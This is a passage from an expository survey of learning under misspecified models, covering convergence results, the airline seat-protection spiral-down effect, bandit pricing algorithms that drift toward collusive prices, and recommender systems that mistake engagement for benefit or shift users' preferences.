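In the effort model, effort can't be negative. The best-fitting return is 0.5 at an effort of 0 and rises with effort, but always stays below 1. So in the long run the agent's estimate, and therefore its effort, lies between 0.5 and 1. Efforts in that range can only produce estimates between 0.6 and 0.667, and efforts in that narrower range can only produce estimates between about 0.615 and 0.625. Repeating this step brings the bounds closer to 0.618 from both sides. Repeated best reply therefore gives limits that the Bayesian path must eventually stay within.

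The convergence proof in the 2018 paper uses the same kind of squeeze. It requires a single rest point, the assumptions about the best action given above, and limits on how strongly output responds to actions and conditions. The effort model meets these requirements if effort and the return have upper limits. Under some further technical assumptions, the result also covers a patient agent when output is linear in the unknown condition, as it is here. Such an agent learns about the return whatever level of effort it chooses, so the value of experimenting fades and it ends up acting like an impatient agent.

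A squeeze doesn't work when there are several rest points. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, handle that case by changing where the noise enters. In each period a condition b varies around a fixed average, and output depends on b and on the agent's action. The agent knows how b varies but has the wrong formula for output, so it works out a wrong value of b from what it sees. Its belief about the average is a normal distribution, which it can summarise by its mean θ. The theorem has these main conditions:

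- Output always moves in one direction as b rises, in reality and in the agent's model, and the model can explain any output. The agent therefore infers exactly one value of b each time.
- For each belief there is a single best action, chosen from a continuous range.
- The agent's misreading of b has a fixed upper limit, and changes at a limited rate as the action changes.
- The agent's remaining uncertainty affects its action less and less over time, at a sufficient rate.

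Under these conditions, belief and action converge with probability one. To see why, write b̃ for the value of b that the agent infers. Its mean belief follows

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γₜ(b̃ₜ₊₁ − θₜ),

where γₜ shrinks like 1/t. Let g(θ) be the average of b̃ − θ when the agent acts on the belief θ. If g is positive, the agent keeps inferring conditions better than it believed and its belief drifts up. If g is negative, the belief drifts down. As with the seller's frequencies, on a slower clock the path approaches a smooth curve, here the solution of the differential equation z′ = g(z). Because the belief is a single number, it can only move up or down until it reaches a point where g is zero.

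Every such point is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but belief converges only to those where g crosses from positive to negative (the theorem assumes that g never touches zero without crossing it). A belief slightly above or below one of these crossings drifts back towards it, whereas a belief near a crossing in the other direction drifts away. The agents' shocks don't need to be normal, as long as the agent thinks they are and the true shocks have a finite variance.

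### Which rest points attract learning

The belief that repels learning can be the true one. In an example from the 2021 paper, people try to match their economic activity to the state of the economy, whose true average is 0. They don't realise that their own activity raises or lowers growth, so they take its effect for a change in underlying conditions. Suppose that an activity level of a adds 2·tanh(a) to the conditions they infer. This function rises by about 2 per unit near zero and levels off at 2. Then

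g(θ) = 2·tanh(θ) − θ,

which is zero at 0 and at about ±1.915. At 0 everyone is right about the economy and does the best thing, and yet learning never converges there. If belief rises by a small amount, activity rises by the same amount, and the conditions people infer rise by about twice as much. Starting from a neutral belief, they end up with lasting optimism or lasting pessimism, each with probability one half, depending on what happens early on.

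The same paper applies the theorem to farmers who judge a new fertiliser with a formula that suits an older technology. Farmers who come to think the fertiliser works well use too much of it. In some versions of the example, others come to think it works badly and use too little. Both groups underestimate the fertiliser's value after costs, so they are too ready to switch to something else.

When the list of actions is finite, however, behaviour can settle on an action only if it is a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*. An ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium requires the action to be optimal under at least one belief over the best-fitting hypotheses. A uniform one requires that, for each of these hypotheses, the action is optimal under some belief confined to that hypothesis and others that predict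 the same results from the action.

For the assistant that offers short, medium or long completions, offering only medium ones is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a uniform one. It is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because medium completions are best when the assistant's belief is split evenly between the two best-fitting acceptance rates, 0.25 and 0.75. It isn't uniform because medium completions aren't best under either rate alone. As the assistant's belief swings, it keeps moving away from medium completions.

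An action is a uniformly strict equilibrium if it is strictly better than every alternative under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses. This stricter condition guarantees that there are starting beliefs from which behaviour converges to the action with a probability as close to one as desired, however patient the agent is. The assistant that believes the acceptance rate is 0.6 and keeps showing suggestions at a loss meets the condition, because only one hypothesis fits its data best, and under that hypothesis showing suggestions is strictly better than staying quiet. With suitable starting beliefs, the assistant can therefore be made very likely to settle into this harmful behaviour.

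The economy example, where the true belief strictly justifies its action and still repels learning, differs because people there choose from a continuous range of actions. Even the smallest change in belief then changes the action and therefore the data. With a finite list, the same action stays strictly best after a small enough change in belief, so the data don't change. If people in the economy could choose only activity levels in steps of 0.1, they would keep choosing 0 as long as their belief stayed within 0.05 of it, and the true belief would attract learning again, though only from very close by.

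An equilibrium that attracts learning from nearby beliefs may not be reachable from every starting belief. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a uniformly strict equilibrium has a positive chance of being reached from every full-support starting belief if the agent thinks its actions have no effect on outcomes. The same holds for a sufficiently patient agent that thinks it can learn nothing about one action from the results of another. In other cases, even a unique, uniformly strict equilibrium can have no chance of being reached from some full-support starting beliefs.

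### Odds that fall on average

Proofs of this kind have to show that belief stays near a rest point despite an unlucky run of observations. When the model is correct, the standard tool is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The odds of any false hypothesis against the true one have this property, and since they can't be negative, they must converge. This argument fails when the model is wrong. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) partly restores it by ranking hypotheses by predictive accuracy, using an order that refines the comparison of KL divergences.

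In the acceptance-rate example from the first section, the true rate is 0.5, and 0.6 fits better than 0.3. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 by 0.5, and each rejection multiplies them by 1.75. The average multiplier is 1.125, so the odds of the worse hypothesis rise on average, even though they almost surely go to zero. A few long runs of rejections pull the average up. Taking the fourth root of the odds avoids this problem. Its multipliers are about 0.841 and 1.150, which average 0.996, so it falls on average.

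A non-negative quantity that falls on average is unlikely to ever rise far above its starting point. If it starts at one hundredth of the level at which the agent would change its action, the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most 1%. So if the better hypothesis keeps this advantage for all beliefs near a rest point, an agent that starts close enough will probably stay close and converge. Frick and colleagues use their ranking to give conditions under which beliefs converge from nearby starting points or from any starting point, without working out the whole path of learning. Their results also cover groups of people who learn from one another.

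### When a small error has a large effect

A small misspecification is often nearly harmless. If the agent in the effort model thinks its ability is 1.1 when it is 1, it settles on an effort of about 0.951 and loses 0.0012, less than 0.1% of its payoff. The loss is small because the agent's effort is only slightly wrong, and the payoff hardly changes near the best effort.

For the overconfident policymaker, the same error of 0.1 can be very costly. At the rest point, the pessimism x has to explain both the original overestimate Δ and the loss kx that the pessimism itself causes:

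x = Δ + kx, so x = Δ/(1 − k).

With k = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.1 leads to a belief that is wrong by 10 and a loss of 9.9 per period. The size of the initial mistake is a poor guide to the resulting loss unless one also knows how strongly the agent's reactions feed back into its data. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, derives an upper limit on the loss a wrong model can cause once behaviour has settled, for a broad class of problems in which current actions affect future circumstances.

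Whether people learn the truth can also depend on the strength of the feedback. If activity added 0.9·tanh(a) to the conditions people inferred, instead of 2·tanh(a), zero would be the only rest point. People would then learn the economy's true state even though they misunderstood the economy in the same way.

Small errors in a model can also have large effects when learning is slow. In a working-paper version of their article, Frick, Iijima and Ishii study agents that pay for information and agents that act one after another and learn from those before them. With a correct model these agents learn the truth, but an arbitrarily small misspecification can make learning fail completely. An agent that is nearly sure of the truth has little reason to buy more information, so the evidence supporting its belief becomes weaker, and even a tiny steady bias can outweigh it.

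## Booking and pricing systems that ignore how customers respond

Most commercial systems are simpler than the agents discussed so far, which revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. These systems forecast demand from past sales, take the action that would be best if the forecast were right, record the result and repeat. Airlines use this method to decide how many seats to hold back for passengers who will pay the full fare, and it can fail badly when those passengers would also accept a cheaper ticket. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this failure, in which full-fare sales, the number of seats held back and the airline's revenue all keep falling.

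### How an airline decides how many seats to protect

Suppose a flight sells identical seats at a full fare F and a discount fare f. The airline chooses a protection level, the number of seats it will sell only at the full fare, and offers discount tickets until only that many seats remain. Protecting one more seat gives up a sure discount sale for a possible full-fare sale. If D is the demand for full-fare tickets, it pays to protect the y-th seat as long as

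F · P(D ≥ y) > f.

This is Littlewood's rule, from 1972. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline protects another seat as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare is above 25%. The protection level is then the 75th percentile of the forecast for D, or in general the quantile at γ = 1 − f/F. The rule is still in use. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) applies a rule of the same form to premium-cabin seats that an airline could release to economy passengers.

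Littlewood's rule is correct if discount customers book first and full-fare demand, D, doesn't depend on how many discount tickets are on sale. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an early abstract with the same title as the article, point out that "demand for full-fare tickets" isn't well defined for flexible customers, because what they buy depends on what else is available.

### Fifty customers for sixty seats

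Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, adapts an example from Cooper and colleagues with numbers that are easy to check by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and each flight attracts 50 customers. All of them would pay 400, but they buy a ticket for 100 if one is available. The airline earns the most by offering no discount tickets, and it happens to start with a protection level of 60, which reserves every seat for full-fare customers. It sells 50 full-fare tickets and records a demand of 50.

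For the next flight it therefore protects 50 seats. That puts 10 discount tickets on sale, 10 customers buy them, and the recorded full-fare demand drops to 40. The airline's forecast gives equal weight to every past flight, and the run continues like this:

| Flights | Protected seats | Full-fare sales | Discount sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
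| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The protection level drops only once the newest, lowest figure makes up three-quarters of all records, so each stage lasts until the total number of flights has quadrupled. Even so, an airline with one flight a day would lose three-quarters of its revenue in under nine months.

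Eventually the airline's forecast of full-fare demand approaches zero and it sells no full-fare tickets, so it sees no reason to doubt the forecast. Occasional experiments wouldn't correct the error, because the airline pools all its records into one forecast. If it withdrew the discount tickets on one flight in ten, it would sell 50 full-fare tickets on those flights, but nine records in ten would still be zero, so the 75th percentile would be too. To discover its mistake, the airline would have to compare flights with different protection levels. A forecast that allowed full-fare demand to depend on the protection level would soon show that withdrawing a discount ticket adds a full-fare sale.

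The customers in this example gain from the airline's mistake. Each of them saves 300, and together they save exactly what the airline loses.

Other customers can lose, as an example from Kleywegt and colleagues shows. A 100-seat flight has fares of 1 and 0.7. Three groups book one after another, each with 50 people on average. The first buys only discount tickets, the second takes the cheaper ticket if it is available, and the third buys only full-fare tickets. The airline believes there are two groups of 75, one for each fare. Based on that model alone, it would protect 70 seats for full-fare customers, but the best level is 95. If it keeps adjusting the level to its full-fare sales, the level spirals down from 100 to zero, the worst possible value. Expected revenue is about 96.5 with 95 protected seats, 91 with 70 and 71 with none, so the airline would earn much more if it never updated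 its wrong model. About 43 of the 50 people in the last group get a seat at the best protection level, but only about 4 do when the airline protects none.

### Where the protection level settles

Cooper and colleagues proved several results about the limit, which Eijken sets out. The simplest assume that all customers are flexible, that the same number arrive for every flight, and that the airline records even the customers it has to turn away. The outcome then depends on the number of customers:

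- If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level never rises. It reaches zero after a finite number of flights and stays there.
- If there are exactly as many customers as seats, the level stays where it started.
- If there are more customers than seats, the level rises until the airline sells only full-fare tickets, which is the best policy.

This happens because the airline counts every customer who doesn't get a discount ticket as full-fare demand. With 60 seats and a protection level of ℓ, it sells 60 − ℓ discount tickets. If there are 50 customers, the count is therefore 10 below ℓ (or zero, if ℓ is under 10), and if there are 70, it is 10 above. Each time the airline moves the level towards the count, the count shifts by the same amount in the same direction.

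The same reasoning applies to any forecasting method that eventually matches a stable stream of data. If the protection level settles at ℓ, the airline records the demand it observes at ℓ, and its forecast approaches the distribution of that demand. Barring sudden jumps in that distribution, ℓ must then be its γ-quantile. As in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the airline's action affects the data it uses to choose that action, although the airline never assigns a probability to any hypothesis. With 50 customers and 60 seats, only ℓ = 0 satisfies the condition.

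When demand is random, the fares can decide which way the level goes. Suppose the demand recorded on each flight follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and its mean equals the current protection level, as it might if flexible customers just fill the plane on average. The airline forecasts with the average of its records and protects the γ-quantile, which is θ = σ·Φ⁻¹(γ) above that average, where Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution. If Lₖ is the protection level after k flights, then

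E[Lₖ₊₁ | past] = Lₖ + θ/(k + 1).

If the discount fare is more than half the full fare, γ is below one half and θ is negative. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the level falls without limit with probability one. The model allows negative levels, but a real airline would stop at zero. If the discount fare is less than half the full fare, the level rises without limit. At exactly half, θ is zero and the level is a martingale that converges to a random value, which depends on early bookings. The drift is slow. With fares of 1 and 0.7 and a σ of 10, the expected fall is about 27 seats after 100 flights and 39 after 1,000.

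### Sales that never enter the records

Airlines also lose information when tickets sell out. If an airline reserves 50 seats for full-fare passengers and sells them all, demand was at least 50, but a simple record shows exactly 50. Forecasts built on such records are too low. Inventory systems have the same problem. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates a standard forecasting method that ignores shortages, and stock levels deteriorate after every stockout. The paper calls the simulation unrealistic because any real inventory manager would step in and correct the forecast.

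Two methods avoid this problem when demand for each fare really is independent of what else is on sale. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, record a sold-out flight as, for example, "demand of at least 50". They then fit the distribution that agrees with all such records and assumes as little else as possible, and prove that the protection level converges to the best one. Van Ryzin and McGill's method, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, doesn't forecast demand. It raises the protection level when the protected seats sell out and lowers it when they don't, and this level also provably converges to the best one.

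These methods don't protect an airline whose customers switch between fares. In Eijken's example, the airline already sees every customer, so it has no missing sales to reconstruct. Van Ryzin and McGill's rule wouldn't help either. The 50 customers never fill the plane's 60 seats, so the rule would keep lowering the protection level.

Eren and Maglaras include an extension for discount customers who pay the full fare once the discount tickets are gone. Eijken simulated a standard seat-allocation method modified to allow for this switching, which reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. He also warns that a method can stop the spiral and still earn little. The problem is still being studied. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) describes the assumption that fare classes are independent as the main limitation of the classical models, attributes the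 spiral to it, and aims to build models without it.

### Sellers that leave out their rivals

An airline that spirals down mostly hurts itself, but competing sellers that ignore each other can hurt their customers. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies two sellers that set prices with bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options earns the most. Each algorithm models its seller's profit as depending only on that seller's own price and random noise, so it wrongly treats the effect of the rival's price as noise.

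The algorithms belong to a family known as UCB, for upper confidence bound. In the basic version, the algorithm gives each price an index in period t,

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the price, and it charges the price with the highest index. The second term favours prices with few trials, so the algorithm keeps experimenting, but less and less often. For a single seller facing stable demand, this provably finds the best price without any assumption about the shape of demand. The only thing wrong with the model here is the missing rival.

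In the simulations, a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units, and has no costs. If both sellers understood the market and competed, they would charge 0.40. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 0.80. The noise in profit was uniform between −1/δ and 1/δ, where δ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Hansen and colleagues ran the algorithms 500 times at each noise level, for two million periods per run, and looked at the last thousand periods of each run.

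| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Runs with the two prices within a cent | 3% | 4% | 7% | 25% | 54% | 64% | 69% |

Prices end up close to the competitive level when experiments are noisy and approach the monopoly level when experiments are informative. The results were similar with a different demand curve and with a different index algorithm.

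At a price of 0.75, each seller earns about a third more than at 0.40. Under the same demand formula, consumer surplus falls by half, and buyers lose more than twice as much as the two sellers gain.

### Why clearer experiments lead to higher prices

Suppose that a seller raises its price by one cent while its rival's stays the same. It loses 0.009 units of sales. If its rival raises its price at the same time, it loses only 0.003, because fewer customers leave for the rival. A seller that ignores its rival attributes the whole change to its own price. So if the two prices move together, the seller infers a slope of −0.3 instead of −0.9, and raising its price looks much safer than it is. (Hansen and colleagues describe this as overestimating price sensitivity. The coefficient does go up, from −0.9 to −0.3, but customers then appear less sensitive to price.)

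The prices move together because the algorithms are alike and receive similar data. Hansen and colleagues prove this for the extreme case with two possible prices, high and low, and no noise. The low price earns a seller more whatever its rival charges, but both earn more if both charge the high price. The proof goes as follows:

1. In the first two periods, each algorithm tries each price once. Whether the two happen to try them in the same order or in opposite orders, they finish with identical records.
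2. Identical records give identical indices. From the third period on, the sellers therefore always charge the same price.
3. From then on, they can only compare both charging the high price with both charging the low price, and the first pays more. The algorithms still test the low price, but together and ever more rarely, so the share of periods at the low price goes to zero.

Charging the low price while the rival charges the high one would expose the mistake. Each seller does this at most once, in the first two periods, and later data outweigh the result.

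When the random shocks are large, the sellers' early experiments are nearly independent of each other, and each seller learns that the low price earns more. The theorem doesn't specify how much noise is needed, and Hansen and colleagues leave that question open.

A different way of experimenting also prevents the high prices. Hansen and colleagues tested an algorithm that picks a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price with the best record so far. Its median price was between 0.41 and 0.42 at every level of noise, although it also took no account of the rival. So the high prices require both a model that omits the rival and experiments that become synchronized.

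According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, economists usually explain prices above the competitive level by saying either that sellers threaten to punish a rival that undercuts them or that one of them fails to maximise its own profit. Hansen's sellers can't make threats, since they don't observe each other's prices, but they do fail to maximise profit. At the highest signal-to-noise ratio they earned 81% of what they could have earned against their rival's actual prices. A seller that knew its rival would stay at 0.75 would cut its own price to about 0.52 and earn about a quarter more.

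A better model would end this particular arrangement, but it wouldn't guarantee competitive prices. Hansen and colleagues cite work by Calvano and others in which algorithms that observe rivals' prices also learn to keep prices high. Because the two sellers together profit from ignoring each other, Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". They consider it an open question whether competition law should treat the choice of such a model as a concern.

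The results also depend on the learning method. Hansen and colleagues contrast their work with a 2015 paper by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, in which two sellers repeatedly fit a linear monopoly model and set their prices using it. In that paper, the sellers may or may not end up with high prices, depending on which demand parameters they already know. This is much harder for an outsider to check than the amount of noise.

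Field evidence is thin. Hansen and colleagues looked at the top two sellers of each of 830 best-selling products on Amazon, using prices collected in 2014 and 2015. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near zero and near one. The top two sellers' prices were higher relative to other sellers' where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. That fits the theory, but the data don't show the sellers' algorithms or costs, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism caused these patterns.

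### A wrong demand line that finds the right price

A seller can also use a wrong demand model and still end up at the best price. Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing*, consider a monopolist that fits a straight line to demand that is really curved. The seller works in stages:

1. It charges its current price p for a number of periods, and then p + δ for the same number.
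2. It fits a line α − βp to the sales from this stage alone, by least squares.
3. It moves to the price that would be best if the line were right, α/(2β), and starts again with a longer stage and a smaller δ.

Besbes and Zeevi prove that the price converges in probability to the one that maximises true revenue. The reason is that a line through two nearby points on a curve is almost the tangent. If λ(p) is the true demand curve and λ′(p) its slope, the line has approximately the right height and slope at the current price. The next price is therefore about

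p/2 − λ(p)/(2λ′(p)).

If the price stops changing, it must satisfy λ(p) + pλ′(p) = 0, the condition for maximum revenue under the true curve. The line can be badly wrong at other prices, because the seller needs only its height and slope at the current price to tell whether a small price change would raise revenue.

If demand at price p is e^(−0.5p), the best price is 2 and the formula reduces to p/2 + 1. A seller that starts at 4 therefore moves to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, halving its distance from the best price each time. Once the price settles at 2, the seller's line predicts no sales at a price of 4, where true demand is about 0.135. The seller never discovers this error, but it still charges the best price.

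The proof requires that the curve not bend too sharply, so that each step brings the price closer to the best one. Specifically, ½·λ|λ″|/(λ′)² must stay below 1, and in this example it is exactly one half. Random shocks to demand must have thin tails, and δ must shrink slowly enough, compared with the growing length of the stages, that the difference in sales between the two prices can still be detected despite the noise. With suitable choices, the revenue lost over T periods grows no faster than about √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Even a seller that knows demand is linear can't guarantee slower growth than √T.

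Two features of the scheme make the error harmless, and the scheme can fail if either is missing. The first is that the seller estimates both the intercept and the slope of the demand line. If the seller instead fixes the intercept at 1, the true demand at a price of zero, and estimates only the slope, the price settles at about 1.39, where true demand is half the intercept. The seller then loses about 6% of its revenue. With other demand curves, the price may swing back and forth forever. Besbes and Zeevi compare the convergence to a wrong price with the spiral-down effect. In this example, though, customers benefit because they pay less than the monopolist's best price.

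The second feature is that the data come from prices close to the current one. If the seller pools all its past data, its line no longer approximates the tangent. For the same demand curve, Besbes and Zeevi simulated sellers that started at a price of 4.5 and pooled their data. After 10,000 periods, the most common price was around 2.75, while sellers that used only recent data clustered around 2. Pooling did less harm in another set of simulations, where the starting price was 1. Over 1,000 periods, the linear model earned between 80% and 97% of the maximum revenue when demand was curved, compared with 87% to 95% when it was linear.

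Discarding old data helps only if the model includes the effect that matters. An airline whose model has no parameter for the effect of discount tickets on full-fare sales would spiral down faster if it forecast from its latest flight alone, and would protect no seats by the seventh flight. The monopolist that alternated between prices of 2 and 10 had a parameter for the effect of price, but the range permitted for that parameter excluded the true value.

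Besbes and Zeevi's scheme also relies on demand staying the same while the seller tests two prices. Suppose both of Hansen's sellers used it and there were no noise. If each ran its tests while the other's price stayed fixed, it would measure the true slope of −0.9, and prices would converge to the competitive 0.40. If both started at the same price and raised it by δ at the same moment, each would measure a slope of −0.3 and move straight to the monopoly price of 0.80. The sellers would have the same model in both cases, so the difference in price would come only from the timing of their tests.

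## Recommender systems that treat clicks as wants

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees next. A seller can measure the revenue it is trying to increase, but a recommender system usually has only records of users' behaviour, not a direct measure of whether they benefit. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes.

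A recommender system that treats clicks as a sign of what people want fails to account for the fact that people click on things they would not choose on reflection, and that what the system shows them can change what they like.

### A model with two decision processes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. They compare it to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. The platform makes the same mistake if it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

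In their model, two processes decide whether a user keeps scrolling. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A session depends on four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
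- p is the chance, after each item, that system 1 wants another. The user then continues without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quantity moreishness.

Once system 2 has had enough, the user gains nothing more but can't leave until system 1 also loses interest. On average, this gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

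The first term in each formula covers the period when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the period after that. The user knows the average benefit of a visit and stays away if that average is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.8, and the platform can change only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness p | Average items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
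| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tests small changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions will raise p to 10/11 and stop there, because less moreishness shortens sessions and more drives the user away. At that point the user gains nothing from the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness varies. Measured engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits.

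Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform kept p at 0 and made its content interesting for longer, with q = 8/9, the user would again view nine items on average, but the benefit would be 18 instead of 6. Some moreishness can also help if moreish content is more valuable. If v̄ is 3 + p, for example, the user's benefit peaks at about 11.5, when p is 0.55 and a session lasts about 6 items. Session length peaks at nearly 20 items, where the benefit is again zero.

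### Why a better model may not be enough

Even if the platform adds moreishness to its model, it can't tell from session lengths alone which of the two processes is keeping the user there. Swapping q and p doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so perfect records of them wouldn't let the platform distinguish a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 from one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. At the values above, the first gains 9 per session and the second gains nothing.

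Surveys can separate these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that once sessions are long enough, the average benefit rises with session length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. A platform could therefore ask users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent and how long they meant to stay. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so the paper suggests using them to find out where engagement is a good guide to benefit.

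Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper shows that maximising engagement hurts users only if the most engaging content is more moreish than the content that is best for them, or holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item. A long series of instructional videos can hurt users in the second way if one short video would have taught them as much, even if nobody watches on impulse.

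The argument depends on treating system 2's preferences as the real ones. Economists have often trusted choices over statements, because what people say they want may not predict what they do. Someone who asks for documentaries and watches comedies may enjoy comedies. The model also assumes that people correctly judge what a visit is worth, so on average they never do worse than by staying away, though people who misjudge it could. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier, which suggests that the benefit may be near zero or negative for some users.

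### Learning from clicks that the system produced

In the model so far, a platform chooses among fixed kinds of content. A working recommender also retrains on its users' responses, which its earlier choices have influenced.

Suppose a list shows two videos, and whichever is at the top gets most of the clicks. Video A gets 65% of the clicks when it is at the top, and video B gets 75% when it is at the top, so users like B more. A recommender that ranks by total clicks and happens to start with A at the top records 65% for A and leaves it there. As with the airline's pooled forecast, occasionally swapping the videos wouldn't reveal the mistake unless the recommender compared them in the same position.

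*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) shows the effect on a larger scale by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item at a time. Users knew most of what an item was worth to them, but position also affected their choices, and an item in second place had to look about 74% better than the item in first place to be chosen over it. The recommenders treated these choices as evidence of taste.

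The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar, and measured how much the two users' choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, based on users' true tastes. When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level, without a matching gain for users. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of the user they were paired with.

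This is a feedback loop, but the simulation doesn't show that it settles into a stable state. The simulation ran for a limited time, new items kept arriving, and no user could choose the same item twice. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting the data differently to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test, this increased users' benefit and reduced the excess overlap.

### When recommendations change what people like

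If tastes change in response to recommendations, even an accurate model of current tastes can do harm. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) is an early mathematical treatment of this problem. In its simulation, each item has a score for the user's interest, which is positive if the user likes the item. A higher score makes a click more likely. Each click moves the score by a fixed amount, and each time the item is shown but not clicked, the score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

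If a click on an item adds 0.01 to its score, then at a score of 1 the chance of a click is about 73%, and each showing raises the score by 0.0046 on average. At a score of −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. If the system keeps showing the item, the score goes to plus or minus infinity with probability one. The chance of a click then approaches one or zero, so the user's behaviour settles even though their interest never does.

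Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. The user's interests became extreme fastest under a recommender given the items that clicks reinforced most, followed by one given the user's exact current interests. The change was slower under two bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendation. The more accurate recommenders did more harm because they were quicker to find and repeat the items that held the user's attention. Jiang and colleagues propose countering this with a steadily growing supply of new items and a limit on how often the system shows each one.

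The result assumes that each click increases the user's interest. If each click slightly reduced it instead, the score would drift back towards zero. The theorem doesn't establish how often clicks increase interest.

A recommender that plans ahead can get more clicks by changing people's tastes. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of cooking videos, however many the system shows. The same user clicks on 40% of angry political videos at first, but each one shown raises that chance by 5 percentage points, up to 90%. Over 20 showings, cooking videos get 12 clicks on average and political videos get about 15. A system that maximises only the next click shows cooking videos, while one that maximises total clicks and has learned how tastes change shows political videos.

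In this example, the better model of the user leads to the worse result if the user would not have wanted their tastes changed. This happens because the objective counts clicks the same whether the system satisfied the user's tastes or changed them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the incentive to change tastes in systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones.

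The paper proposes that designers predict such shifts before they release a system. A neural network learns from records of what users saw and chose, and estimates how their preferences would change under a new recommender. The designers then compare these preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the same users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. The measure of distance is

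the sum, over the items chosen, of (value under the induced preferences − value under the safe preferences).

If an item's value is its chance of a click, and the user's interest in political videos would otherwise have stayed at 40%, the 20 political videos have a value of 15.25 under the new tastes and 8 under the old ones, a distance of 7.25. Subtracting that distance from the engagement of 15.25 leaves 8, less than the 12 for cooking videos, so a system with this penalty would show cooking videos.

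Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users. The system trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A system that considered only the immediate response did the same to a lesser degree, so short-sighted systems are not automatically safe. On the paper's measure, the reinforcement learning system was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences.

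The method has two weaknesses. It penalises every departure from the safe preferences, so it would also discourage a system from helping someone discover a lasting love of jazz. And it infers preferences from choices using an assumed relationship between the two, so if people click on things they don't want, its estimates can be wrong too. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

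### What users say about their feeds

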